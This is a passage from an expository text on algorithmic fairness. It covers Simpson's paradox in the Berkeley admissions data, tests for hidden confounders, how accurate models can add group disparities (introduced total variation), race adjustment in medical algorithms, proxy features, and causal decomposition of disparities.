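A gap in rates does not prove that the decision-makers treated the groups differently. In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley received 12,763 applications for graduate study. It admitted about 44 percent of the 8,442 men and 35 percent of the 4,321 women. In 1975, the statistician Peter Bickel and two colleagues found no significant difference between men's and women's admission rates in most departments.

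Across the six largest departments, the admission rates were about 44 percent for men and 30 percent for women, yet four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. One admitted 82 percent of its 108 female applicants and 62 percent of its 825 male applicants. Another admitted 7 percent of the women and 6 percent of the men. The overall gap arose because most women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. About half the men applied to the two departments with the highest admission rates, but only 7 percent of the women did.

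Such a reversal is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a difference between two groups shrinks or changes direction when an analyst divides the population by a third variable. Sex may influence admission directly, through the committees' decisions, and indirectly, through the applicant's choice of department. Demographic parity combines the two routes. Bickel and colleagues compared applicants within departments to isolate the direct route, and concluded that the committees showed no pattern of discrimination. Their comparison does not settle whether the indirect route is acceptable, since departments may themselves have discouraged women from applying.

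Comparing within departments isolates the direct effect only if no hidden factor influences both the choice of department and the admission decision. The statistician William Kruskal raised this objection in the 1970s and suggested state of residence as a possible hidden factor. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) adds technical skill as another candidate and notes that later work on fairness mostly ignored the problem.

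A hidden factor can conceal discrimination. In an invented example, a department receives applications from 100 men, half of them well prepared. Women expect a cold welcome, so only 50 apply, all of them well prepared. The committee admits 80 percent of the well-prepared men and 40 percent of the others, or 60 percent of all the men. It also admits 60 percent of the women. The overall rates are equal, but a well-prepared woman's chance of admission is 20 percentage points lower than a well-prepared man's, and this gap can't be detected if the files don't record preparation.

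### A test that allows for hidden factors

Bhadane and colleagues asked what the Berkeley data can establish if such factors may exist. They considered three definitions of fairness for the committees. In the first, the causal graph has no arrow from sex to admission. In the second, intervening on sex while holding the department fixed leaves the admission rate unchanged. In the third, no applicant's result at a given department would have been different if their sex had been different. The second condition is weaker than the others, but all three put the same constraints on the data, so the same test applies to all three.

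The test uses inequalities that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1995. Their logic is simple. If sex has no direct effect, then each person would either get into a given department or fail to, regardless of sex. Let s be the share of people who would get in. The women who applied there and got in all belong to this share, so they make up at most s of all the women. The men who applied there and failed belong to the remainder, so they make up at most 1 − s of all the men. If nothing influences both sex and the hidden factors, s is the same for women and men, and for every department d

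P(applied to d and admitted | woman) + P(applied to d and rejected | man) ≤ 1

The same holds with the sexes swapped. A sum above one would show that sex had a direct effect. Bhadane and colleagues also prove that, for data of this kind, if every sum is at most one, some model without a direct effect fits the data exactly. So no sharper test is possible using only sex, department and decision.

Bhadane and colleagues applied the test to the six largest departments. In a million random draws of the admission probabilities, weighted by how well each fits the data, none violated an inequality. They conclude that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these data. This contradicts the usual lesson of the Berkeley case, that the figures showed the committees had not discriminated.

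However, the test could not have given any other result with these figures. A department's sum can't exceed the share of women who applied there plus the share of men who did. This limit is highest, at about 44 percent, for a department that drew 32 percent of the women and 12 percent of the men. Even if that department had admitted every man and rejected every woman, its sum would have been far below one. Hidden factors could in principle explain even that pattern, because under the model, the men who applied there could be exactly those who would get in.

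Bounds on the size of the direct effect are just as wide. Bhadane and colleagues give a formula for the lowest and highest effect consistent with the data. By this formula, in the department that admitted 82 percent of its female applicants, being a woman could have lowered the chance of admission by more than 80 percentage points or raised it by about 80.

### What a known graph makes testable

Theorem 1 concerns what data can show without a causal graph. With a graph, an analyst can sometimes calculate a causal effect from observational data. Makhlouf and colleagues call a quantity *identifiable* if all models with the same graph and the same observed probabilities give it the same value. In their example, the effect of class level on firing is identifiable because location is the only confounder and the district records it. An unrecorded confounder could make the effect impossible to calculate,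 no matter how many teachers the data covered.

In the Berkeley case, the key assumption is that no hidden factor affects both department and admission. If this and the graph's other assumptions hold, all three versions of fairness imply that sex and admission are independent within each department. Evidence against this independence is therefore evidence of a direct effect of sex on admission.

Equal rates for women and men within a department do not prove that sex has no effect on applicants' results, because opposite effects can cancel. Bhadane and colleagues construct a model in which every applicant's result within a department would change if their sex did, but half would gain and half would lose, so the rates are equal. An analyst can rule out such cancellation only by making a further assumption, such as faithfulness.

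In a Dutch dataset on doctoral awards, the conclusion about fairness depends on what is assumed about hidden factors. The dataset covers 5,239 doctoral students at a large university between 2011 and 2021, of whom 6.57 percent of the men and 3.68 percent of the women graduated with distinction. Thijs Bol analysed the data in 2023 and found that this gap, unlike the one at Berkeley, remains among students in the same academic field. If no hidden factor influences both the choice of field and the award, the awards were unfair. Bhadane and colleagues found that the data satisfy all the inequalities, so if such a factor may exist, it remains unclear whether the awards were unfair. Their re-analysis did not use the sex of the supervisors and examiners, which the dataset also records.

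## How accurate prediction can add a disparity through a feature

A model trained on biased labels tends to reproduce their bias, but correcting the labels may not make its predictions fair. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) shows that the most accurate model the features allow can produce a larger gap between groups than the labels contain, or a gap where the labels contain none. The extra gap comes from features that correlate with the sensitive attribute.

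### Introduced total variation

*Introduced total variation* (ITV) is the gap between two groups' average predictions minus the gap between their average labels, both in absolute size:

ITV = |E(Ŷ | A = a₁) − E(Ŷ | A = a₀)| − |E(Y | A = a₁) − E(Y | A = a₀)|

Here E(Ŷ | A = a₁) is the average prediction in group a₁. ITV is positive if the model adds to the gap, zero if it reproduces the gap and negative if it reduces the gap. A model that makes no errors has an ITV of zero.

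The hiring firm's model has a prediction gap of 0.10 and a label gap of 0.20, so its ITV is −0.10. The gap shrinks because the model satisfies equalized odds. When labels and predictions are both yes-or-no, equalized odds makes the prediction gap equal to the label gap times the difference between the true and false positive rates, here 0.20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.10. This difference is never more than one, so a model that satisfies equalized odds can't add to the gap. Swapping labels and predictions in this argument shows that a model can't reduce the gap if it satisfies predictive parity both above and below the cut-off.

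Ashurst and colleagues also prove a relation using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the predictions and the sensitive attribute, minus that between the labels and the attribute, equals the model's violation of equalized odds minus its violation of sufficiency.

### All-or-nothing predictions

In the first example, a model uses an applicant's degree to predict whether they will pass a hiring test. Of the men, 80 percent studied maths and 20 percent statistics, and for women the shares are reversed. The pass rate is 51 percent for mathematicians and 49 percent for statisticians. Men therefore pass at a rate of 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506 and women at 0.494, a gap of 0.012.

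The best prediction depends on the *loss function*, the measure of error that training minimises. Zero-one loss counts wrong yes-or-no predictions, and the best model under it predicts a pass for every mathematician and a fail for every statistician. It therefore predicts a pass for 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women, so the gap is 0.6 and the ITV is 0.588. Squared error instead allows predictions between 0 and 1, and the best prediction is the average label of people with the same features. The model predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, so the group averages are again 0.506 for men and 0.494 for women, and the ITV is zero.

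The all-or-nothing model creates a disparity while adding almost no accuracy. It is right 51 percent of the time. With equal numbers of men and women, predicting that everyone passes would be right 50 percent of the time and would produce no gap.

*Mind the Gap* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) splits such a gap into the part that comes from past decisions and the part that comes from the cut-off. In its example, a company has hired 49 percent of female and 51 percent of male applicants, and its new model predicts an applicant's probability of being hired from gender alone. If the company hires everyone whose predicted probability is above one half, it hires every man and no woman. Of this gap of 100 percentage points, 2 come from the past decisions and 98 from the cut-off. A cut-off can also shrink a gap. If the two probabilities were 60 and 90 percent, the company would hire everyone.

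### Fair labels and a biased early test

Squared error does not always prevent an added gap. In the second example, a model uses the result of an early test to predict who will pass the final test of a music course. Half the women and half the men have high musical aptitude. In both groups, 95 percent of the high-aptitude students and 5 percent of the others pass the final test, so the labels have no gender gap. The early test is biased, however. All high-aptitude men pass it, but only 90 percent of high-aptitude women do. Among the other students, 5 percent of the men and 5 percent of the women pass it.

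The table gives the best predictions under squared error for 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

| Early test | Students | Able students | Prediction without gender | Prediction with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women who passed | 475 | 450 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Men who passed | 525 | 500 | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Women who failed | 525 | 50 | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Men who failed | 475 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.050 |

Ashurst and colleagues report 0.01 for men who failed, but the pass rates in their example give 0.05, because none of these men is able.

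When the model doesn't use gender, its average prediction is 0.48 for women and 0.52 for men, so the ITV is 0.04 even though the labels are fair. Under zero-one loss, the model predicts that everyone will repeat their early result, and the ITV is 0.05. The gap arises because a failed early test is weaker evidence against a woman than against a man, and a model without gender has to treat the two failures alike. When the model uses gender, both averages are 0.5 and the ITV is zero.

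### When an added gap can arise

Ashurst and colleagues derive two conditions from the causal graph. They say a graph allows an *incentive* for ITV if, for some probabilities consistent with the graph, every optimal predictor adds to the gap.

For loss functions in general, the condition is that at least one feature is both statistically connected to the sensitive attribute and useful for predicting the label, given the other features. If no feature is connected to the attribute, the average prediction is the same in every group, so the prediction gap is zero and can't exceed the label gap. If the connected features are useless, an optimal predictor can ignore them. A common cause can connect the attribute and the feature even if the attribute doesn't affect the feature. Degree subject in the hiring test and the early result in the music test both meet the condition.

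Squared error and cross-entropy (a common loss for predicted probabilities) are both *P-admissible*, meaning that the best prediction is the expected label given the features. For P-admissible losses, an incentive also requires that the model does not receive the attribute and that the attribute would improve its predictions. If the attribute is already an input, or the other inputs make it redundant, the average prediction in each group equals the group's average label, so the model reproduces the label gap exactly. In the hiring test, gender is uninformative once the degree is known, so squared error adds no gap. In the music test, gender changes the meaning of a failed test, so the requirement is met.

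A developer can apply these conditions before building a system, knowing only which variables influence which others. A graph of these influences can rule out an incentive, but confirming one requires the actual probabilities.

### Giving the model the sensitive attribute

An optimal model that receives the sensitive attribute therefore adds no gap under a P-admissible loss. In the red-car example, a linear regression could subtract race from a preference for red cars. This result extends that example to relationships of any form.

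Equal group averages do not guarantee fair treatment of individuals. In the music test, adding gender as a feature slightly lowers the prediction for women who passed the early test, from 0.905 to 0.903. Ashurst and colleagues note that able women in this group may consider this unfair, even though the prediction rises by more for women who failed. Averaging the predictions by aptitude shows who benefits.

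| | Without gender | With gender |
|---|---|---|
| Able women | 0.824 | 0.826 |
| Able men | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Less able women | 0.136 | 0.174 |
| Less able men | 0.136 | 0.093 |

The gap between able women and able men stays at about 0.08. Nearly all the gain for women goes to the less able, who make up 475 of the 525 women who failed. Adding gender therefore closes the overall gap by raising the predictions of less able women above those of less able men. Only a better early test would let the model identify the able women who failed.

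Turning the predictions into yes-or-no decisions restores the gap. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model accepts everyone who passed the early test and rejects everyone who failed, whether or not gender is an input. It accepts 47.5 percent of women and 52.5 percent of men. Ashurst and colleagues point out that accepting each person at random with the predicted probability would keep the group rates equal. A woman who failed would then have a 13.6 percent chance of acceptance. But randomising here would lower the share of correct decisions from 90.5 to about 83 percent. This problem does not arise when the prediction itself is the decision, such as the amount an insurer pays out.

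Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, recommend keeping the most accurate estimates and having decision-makers act on any preference for fairness when they use those estimates, for example by setting different cut-offs for different groups. In data on college admissions, they found that including race could improve both equity and efficiency.

### Evidence from medicine

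*Race adjustment*, the use of race as an input to a clinical algorithm, is controversial in American medicine. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) observes that few studies have measured how removing race changes health disparities. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States to predict who would develop bowel cancer within ten years. A recorded family history of the disease raised the odds by 74 percent for White participants but had no detectable effect for Black participants, probably in part because their family histories were less reliably recorded. A record showing no family history was weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient, much as failing the early music test was weaker evidence of low ability for a woman.

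The algorithm without race underestimated the risks of Black participants. They were 69.1 percent of the sample but 66.1 percent of the half with the highest predicted risk, which rose to 74.4 percent after Zink and colleagues added race. The first algorithm therefore put about 48 percent of Black and 55 percent of White participants in the high-risk half, and the second put about 54 percent of Black and 41 percent of White participants there. Cancer was slightly more common among Black participants, at 1.5 percent against 1.3 percent, so adding race corrected the direction of the difference but widened the gap from about 7 to 12 percentage points. ITV doesn't depend on the direction of the difference, so this change would be harmful by that measure.

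Diabetes screening shows a similar pattern. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) reports that a model without race and ethnicity underestimates risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for White patients, while a model that includes them does neither. Including race and ethnicity may have little practical benefit, however. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) estimates an average gain of about $1.50 per person if screening costs $100, even though the race-blind model estimates a 1 percent risk for some Asian patients whose true rate is about 2 percent.

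Adding a group attribute can also make predictions worse for some groups. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) added age group and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnea. The overall error rate on the training data fell from 20.4 to 19.4 percent, but it rose from 19.3 to 21.9 percent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 percent for men under 30. One cause they identify is a model too simple to capture how group attributes combine with each other or with other features. The theoretical guarantee assumes an optimal predictor, and a simple model may be far from optimal for a small group.

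A race adjustment in a standard formula raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients by about 16 percent, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. As *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains, this made their kidneys appear healthier than they were and delayed diagnoses and eligibility for transplants. Ashurst and colleagues' result doesn't support such a formula, because it concerns models that use sound labels to learn what the attribute adds to a prediction.

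Some developers can't use a sensitive attribute in decisions, for legal or other reasons. They can instead use it only in training, to push a model that doesn't take it as an input towards equal selection rates. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that such a model still treats groups differently, through features that correlate with the attribute. The model also discriminates within groups. For example, if a firm raised all statisticians' scores to help women, male statisticians would benefit but female mathematicians would not.

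### Two equally valuable degrees

An overall gap can shrink while one feature carries an effect that it doesn't have in the labels. In Ashurst and colleagues' third example, reviewers score résumés and a model learns to predict the scores from the applicant's degree. Maths and statistics are equally valuable, and the reviewers give 5 points for either. They also unfairly add a point for men and deduct one for women. Men make up 80 percent of the mathematicians and 20 percent of the statisticians. The best predictions under squared error are

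maths: 5 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 5.6

statistics: 5 + 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = 4.4

The model penalises statistics because most people who study it are women. If each degree were 95 percent one gender, the scores would be 5.9 and 4.1.

With equal numbers of men and women, the reviewers' average score is 6 for men and 4 for women. The model's averages are 5.36 and 4.64, so the gap falls from 2 to 0.72 and the ITV is −1.28. The reviewers gave both degrees the same credit, so gender had no effect on their scores through degree. In the model's predictions, that effect is 0.72. A comparison of group averages would not show this added effect and would suggest that the model had reduced the bias.

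Ashurst and colleagues call this difference a *path-specific introduced effect*. It is the size of the attribute's effect on the prediction along chosen causal paths, minus the size of its effect on the label along the corresponding paths. An incentive for it can exist only if one of the chosen paths runs from the attribute to a useful feature and on to the prediction. The attribute must therefore affect the feature, whereas an incentive for ITV requires only that the two be correlated.

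Someone who regards degree as a legitimate hiring criterion might approve the path from gender through degree to the prediction without noticing that it now carries the reviewers' bias. Methods that block only gender's direct influence have the same weakness, because they can shift that influence onto degree.

The example also works without biased reviewers. Suppose the extra points reward coding experience, which is relevant to the job and more common among men. If the model doesn't receive coding experience as a feature, it again scores statisticians lower. A female statistician who can code then gets a lower score than her experience deserves.

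If the model included gender, it would give every man 6 and every woman 4, whatever their degree. This would remove the penalty on statistics degrees but reproduce the reviewers' bias in full. To remove both, the firm could train the model with gender and then give each applicant the average of the predictions for a man and a woman with the same degree, which is 5 for everyone.

### How often random models add a gap

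The graphical conditions are easy to meet, but meeting them shows only that some set of probabilities produces an added gap. To estimate how often this happens, Ashurst and colleagues generated random causal graphs with six variables and assigned random probabilities to them. They drew 1,000 models that met the general condition and another 1,000 that met the stricter condition for P-admissible losses. The ITV was above 0.01 in 20 percent of the first set under zero-one loss, and in 16 percent of the second set under a P-admissible loss. Changing the number of variables or arrows made little difference.

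The simulation shows that an added gap does not depend on carefully chosen numbers. It can't show how common such gaps are in lending or hiring, because real features and labels do not follow randomly drawn probabilities. The percentages also exclude all graphs that fail the conditions, and they give a gap of just over one percentage point the same weight as a gap of sixty. The difference between 20 and 16 percent does not measure the benefit of a better loss function, because the two figures come from different sets of graphs.

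### Added gaps in trained models

Some later studies have compared labels with predictions in real data. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) fitted a logistic regression to the COMPAS data on criminal defendants. Black defendants were about 2.1 times as likely as other defendants to have a high-risk label in the data, and about 2.7 times as likely to receive a high-risk prediction from the model. They also report an earlier study of American mortgage applications, in which a model trained on lenders' past decisions increased the racial bias by more than 13 percent.

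These results are consistent with Ashurst and colleagues' account but don't test it directly. A ratio can worsen while the absolute gap shrinks. If the share of Black defendants classified as high risk had fallen from 40 to 30 percent, then given the two ratios, the gap would have narrowed from about 21 to 19 percentage points. The labels were also COMPAS's own risk scores, divided into high and low, so the regression was trained to reproduce COMPAS's classifications. This makes it harder to accept Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's explanation that biased arrest records caused the increase. The cut-off between high and low risk may have contributed to the increase, as in the hiring test.

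In their analysis of the COMPAS data, Plečko and Bareinboim found that applying a 50 percent cut-off strongly affected the racial difference, under the assumptions of their causal graph. They argue that regulators who allow a feature for business reasons should also decide whether to allow a cut-off to enlarge the difference that arises through it.

Trained models can also add gaps because they fall short of the optimum. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, found that gradient descent, a common training method, gives too much weight to weakly predictive features when data are scarce. This exaggerates differences in how often a model predicts each class. Removing selected features reduced the problem without lowering accuracy. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, prove that standard training can produce a model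 that mostly reflects the majority group, and that learning the minority's distinctive features takes additional training. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) used a simple image-classification task with synthetic biases and found that models added gaps mainly when an image's group was easier to recognise than its class.

Researchers disagree about whether a shortage of data on one group is enough to cause an added gap. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) studies automated scoring of English learners. It measures almost the same quantity as ITV, but without taking absolute values, and traces the added gap to the learners' underrepresentation in the training data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found in experiments that underrepresentation had no clear effect on fairness when the labels were sound. When the labels were biased against a group, adding more of its members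 to the training data sometimes made the results less fair.

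## How common features shaped by sensitive attributes are

The critics' argument matters in practice only if real data contain many features affected by sensitive attributes. Moraffah and colleagues write that statistical notions "select features that are implicitly affected by sensitive features", and add that most features often descend from the sensitive ones in the causal graph. They give no count or reference for the claim about most features. For the claim about selection, they cite only the survey by Makhlouf and colleagues that contains the teacher-firing example.

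### The cited survey

Makhlouf and colleagues object to statistical criteria because group rates can mislead, as in Simpson's paradox, and because plaintiffs claiming disparate treatment must show that the sensitive attribute caused the decision. They don't argue that these criteria select features of any kind.

Most of their evidence comes from invented data. In one example, 12 women and 12 men apply for jobs with fixed or flexible hours.

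| | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible hours | 2 of 8 | 1 of 4 |
| Fixed hours | 3 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| All | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

In one hiring example, demographic parity holds even though women who apply for fixed-hours jobs do better than men. Makhlouf and colleagues suppose that women prefer flexible jobs for family reasons, which would make job type a feature shaped by gender. The example shows that demographic parity can hold when a feature is shaped by a sensitive attribute, but not how often this happens.

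Moraffah and colleagues' claim involves three questions: how often features correlate with the sensitive attribute, how often the attribute affects them, and how often a model that passes a parity test relies on the affected features. Researchers have measured correlation in several datasets. Their evidence on causal influence depends on causal graphs they assumed, and their tests of models that pass a parity test detect association, not influence.

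### Predicting the attribute from other features

One way to measure how strongly other features correlate with a sensitive attribute is to hide the attribute and predict it from them. Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, did this for three datasets, training classifiers on 90 percent of the records and testing them on the rest. The table gives the results for XGBoost. AUC measures how well the classifier ranks people by group, and random guessing gives 0.5.

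| Data | Attribute | AUC | Correct | Correct if always guessing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Gender | 0.94 | 84.6% | 68% |
| Adult, six features | Gender | 0.79 | 74.4% | 68% |
| Communities and Crime | Race | 0.99 | 94.5% | 58% |
| German credit | Gender | 0.71 | 69.0% | 69% |

For the six-feature version of Adult, Cornacchia and colleagues removed gender, age, marital status and race, along with every feature whose correlation with any of these exceeded 0.35. This left education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. The classifier could still rank people by gender fairly well from these features. So in real data too, as in the earlier example of browsing histories, features that each correlate only modestly with gender can reveal it when combined.

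The German credit result is much weaker. The classifier was no more accurate than guessing that every applicant was a man, and a neural network reached an AUC of only 0.51. The test set had just 100 people. The result for Communities and Crime is close to perfect, but each record in that dataset describes an American community, not a person.

Some of the predictability in Adult comes from how the census coded its answers. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) tests whether any single value of a feature reveals a person's group. In Adult's relationship column, "Husband" reveals that someone is male and "Wife" that someone is female. A single code for both spouses would remove this information. Cornacchia and colleagues' reduced dataset of six features omits the relationship column, which probably explains part of the drop in AUC from 0.94 to 0.79.

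Sharma's test compares the odds of belonging to a group among people with a given value with the odds in the whole dataset. Suppose half the people in a dataset are men, but 95 percent of those with some value are. The odds are then 19 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, a ratio of 19. The test flags a feature as a proxy if the ratio for any of its values reaches a level that the analyst chooses. At a level B, the share of group members among people with the value must be at least

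T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole dataset.

The number of proxies an auditor finds depends heavily on this choice. In 2018 census survey data for California, the category "some other race alone" made up 11.7 percent of people but about 29 percent of those without a high-school diploma. Sharma set B at 3, which gives a threshold of 28 percent, so the test flagged educational attainment as a proxy. At B = 19, the threshold would have been 72 percent and education would not have been flagged. Education was also useful for predicting income, since removing it lowered a model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887.

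The results also depend on the measure of association. Mutual information averages over everyone in the data. By this measure, birth in the United States was more informative than birth in China, India or Vietnam about whether someone in Adult was categorized as "Asian-Pacific Islander", presumably because far more people were born in the United States. Sharma's test instead flagged the three Asian countries. Sharma works for the lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

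These figures come from a few widely used datasets. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) calls Adult and COMPAS the two most popular datasets in fairness research. It also notes that sex is almost trivial to infer from marital status in Adult but not in a set of credit card records. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes 15 datasets, eight of them from the United States, that had each appeared in at least three fairness papers. The Adult records date from 1994, the law school records from 1991 and the German credit records from 1973 to 1975, so their correlations may differ from those in a present-day lender's files.

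Lenders also struggle to measure these correlations in their own data because they rarely record race and usually estimate it from names and addresses. Sharma explains that these estimates pull each group's apparent share towards its average in the whole dataset, which makes proxies look weaker than they are.

### From correlation to influence

None of these results shows that the attribute affected the features. Birth in Vietnam strongly predicts that an American is Asian, but a person's race didn't cause them to be born there. Their parents' origins explain both. Sex does affect the entry "Husband", since changing the person's sex would change it to "Wife".

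Le Quy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian network, a graph whose arrows represent statistical dependence between variables, to each of their 15 datasets. Their method searches for the graph that best fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, and allows no arrows out of the label. A graph with an arrow from race to occupation can fit as well as one with the arrow reversed, so counting the arrows out of race would not show how many features race affects.

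Other researchers assume a causal graph. In the model that Kusner and colleagues use for law school data, race and sex influence both of the features (undergraduate grades and the admission test score). Makhlouf and colleagues identify a much smaller share of features as mediators in their analysis of four real datasets. The table lists the mediators they chose and the number of columns in each dataset, including the label. The column counts for the first three datasets come from Le Quy and colleagues.

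| Data | Sensitive attribute | Mediators | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | Race | Poverty rate, divorce rate | 127 |
| COMPAS | Race | Prior offences | 51 |
| German credit | Gender, marital status | Length of employment | 21 |
| Berkeley admissions | Gender | Department | 3 |

The short lists do not show that affected features are rare, because Makhlouf and colleagues needed mediators for their estimates and did not try to find every affected column. For example, Communities and Crime also records median family income, which race could influence as plausibly as it influences the poverty rate.

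Makhlouf and colleagues also tested models of the law school and crime data by comparing each prediction with the one the model would make if race were different. The two sets of predictions differed most between Black and White students in the law school data and between Black and White communities in the crime data. For the crime data, the researchers judged the predictions fair in comparisons of Hispanic or Asian communities with White ones. How much an attribute matters can therefore depend heavily on which groups are compared. However, the models took race as an input, so the differences combine the direct use of race with its influence on other features. They also depend on the assumed graphs.

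Researchers often reuse causal graphs from earlier studies. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) does this for the Adult, German Credit and Open University student datasets. Agreement between papers may therefore reflect a shared source. When researchers learn graphs separately from the same data, the graphs can differ.

In the Adult dataset, a person's sex doesn't affect their age, race or country of birth, but it may affect their education, occupation, working hours, marital status and most of the other columns. Moraffah and colleagues' claim about "most features" is therefore plausible for sex in Adult, though this is a rough judgement based on common sense. The answer for race is less clear, because it depends on what "race" is taken to include.

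The count also depends on which columns an analyst treats as sensitive. Le Quy and colleagues list education and marital status as sensitive attributes in the credit card data, but only sex, race and age in Adult. The same kind of column can therefore be a sensitive attribute in one study and a feature affected by a sensitive attribute in another.

### Models that pass a parity test

Hardt and colleagues' lending policies passed parity tests while using credit scores that may draw on features shaped by sensitive attributes, but one example can't show how common such features are. Ashurst and colleagues' results don't show this either, because they used random graphs to measure how often a model adds to a gap.

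Cornacchia and colleagues come closer by testing trained models. For each person in the Adult test data whom a model predicted to have a low income, they generated 100 altered profiles that the same model predicted to have a high income. They then used a separate classifier to predict the gender of each altered profile. If it classifies most of the profiles made from women's records as male, the income model associates high income with characteristics typical of men.

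They trained seven ordinary models without gender. Among people with high incomes, the share that these models correctly identified differed between women and men by only 2 to 8 percentage points, so the models came close to equal opportunity. But women's altered profiles changed apparent gender far more often than men's. The difference was 67 to 74 points with one method of generating profiles and 76 to 79 with another. For the model closest to equal opportunity, a random forest with a gap of 2 points, the differences were 73 and 77 points.

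The two tests can also disagree in the other direction. Cornacchia and colleagues trained a model to hide gender. Under the first method, it had the smallest difference in changed profiles, 8 points, but its equal-opportunity gap was 14 points. Under the second method, its difference in changed profiles was 54 points.

The large differences that Cornacchia and colleagues interpret as evidence of discrimination can be explained more simply by the makeup of Adult, where, by their figures, about 85 percent of high earners are men. A profile altered to resemble a high earner will therefore tend to resemble a man, even if gender didn't cause any of the features involved. The altered profiles also show only which changes would alter the prediction, so they aren't counterfactuals like the one for Maria.

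Ferrara describes another test, the Equal Treatment Inspector, which checks whether a model treats groups differently even when it selects them at equal rates. For each person, the analyst first calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the prediction. A second model then predicts the person's group from these contributions alone. If it does better than chance, the features affect predictions differently for the two groups.

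The earlier rule of interviewing only engineers with a language certificate illustrates this. It satisfies demographic parity perfectly because it selects women and men at equal rates. But 49 percent of women and 9 percent of men have a certificate without an engineering degree, and the percentages are reversed for a degree without a certificate. With equal numbers of women and men, someone who knew how each feature had counted could guess an applicant's gender correctly 70 percent of the time, so the rule would fail the inspection. It would also fail if something other than gender had produced the difference in qualifications, so this test can't establish influence either.

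### Use of statistical and causal criteria

Makhlouf and colleagues call observational criteria the most commonly used. Ferrara similarly describes standard practice as an auditor computing a measure such as demographic parity and comparing it with a fixed threshold. Both descriptions come from researchers who know the field, but neither is based on a count of audits or studies.

Papers that list fairness criteria differ widely in how many causal ones they include. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 fairness measures, of which only two are causal: counterfactual fairness and a criterion for proxies that Kilbertus and colleagues proposed. Makhlouf and colleagues list 19 causal criteria. These counts depend on what the researchers chose to cover, and a criterion can appear in many surveys without anyone applying it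 to a working system.

Bian and You's table suggests one reason auditors might prefer statistical measures. It classes 16 of the 20 measures as quantitative, but neither of the two causal measures is among them. Le Quy and colleagues also used three statistical measures to compare models across their datasets: demographic parity, equalized odds and the area between the two groups' accuracy curves.

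Lending offers more direct evidence of practice. According to Sharma, lenders check for disparate impact by computing adverse impact ratios, which compare groups' approval rates. Sharma cites a 2026 study in which Emily Black and colleagues reported that lenders often combine human judgement with improvised statistical checks to find proxies, and that many keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Credit scores differ clearly between demographic groups, but lenders have generally agreed that using them is not disparate treatment.

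## Measuring how much of a disparity the attribute causes

Unlike adverse impact ratios, causal measures separate the part of a disparity that the sensitive attribute causes from the part that arises in other ways. They also split the attribute's effect into the part that passes through other recorded variables and the part that doesn't.

### The gap and its parts

In the hiring example, let Y be the outcome (the entrance test score) and M the mediator (degree subject). Y_w is the score a person would get as a woman, and Y_m is the score the same person would get as a man. Y_{w,M_m} is the score the person would get as a woman with the degree they would have chosen as a man. E is the average, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the share of people who get a yes.

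The *total variation* is the observed gap, which demographic parity requires to be zero:

TV = E(Y | woman) − E(Y | man)

Women and men both average 67 on the test, so the total variation is zero.

The *total effect* compares the average if everyone were a woman with the average if everyone were a man:

TE = E(Y_w) − E(Y_m)

This is also zero, because the equations for the test contain no confounder.

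The *natural direct effect* changes gender but leaves the mediators at the values they would have had for men:

NDE = E(Y_{w,M_m}) − E(Y_m)

If women had men's mix of degrees, they would average 60 + 7 + 4 = 71, so the direct effect of being a woman is +4.

The *natural indirect effect* changes only the mediators:

NIE = E(Y_{m,M_w}) − E(Y_m)

Men with women's mix of degrees would average 60 + 3 = 63, so the indirect effect is −4.

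The *spurious* part is the total variation minus the total effect. It comes from confounders, such as the network of former army officers that supplied mostly male applicants. In the teacher-firing example, the observed gap was zero and a low-level class raised the risk of being fired by 8.6 percentage points, so the spurious part was −8.6 points.

Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which mediators the data include. Women gain four points on the test because of its verbal section. If the firm recorded verbal scores separately, they would be a mediator, and the four points would count as an indirect effect instead of a direct one.

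### Twenty-four applicants

Makhlouf and colleagues invent hiring records in which 5 of 12 women and 5 of 12 men get jobs, so the total variation is zero. The total effect depends on whether each applicant would have been hired if they were the other gender. No record can contain these outcomes, so Makhlouf and colleagues supply them for illustration.

| | Hired as women | Hired as men |
|---|---|---|
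| The 12 women | 5 (observed) | 4 (supplied) |
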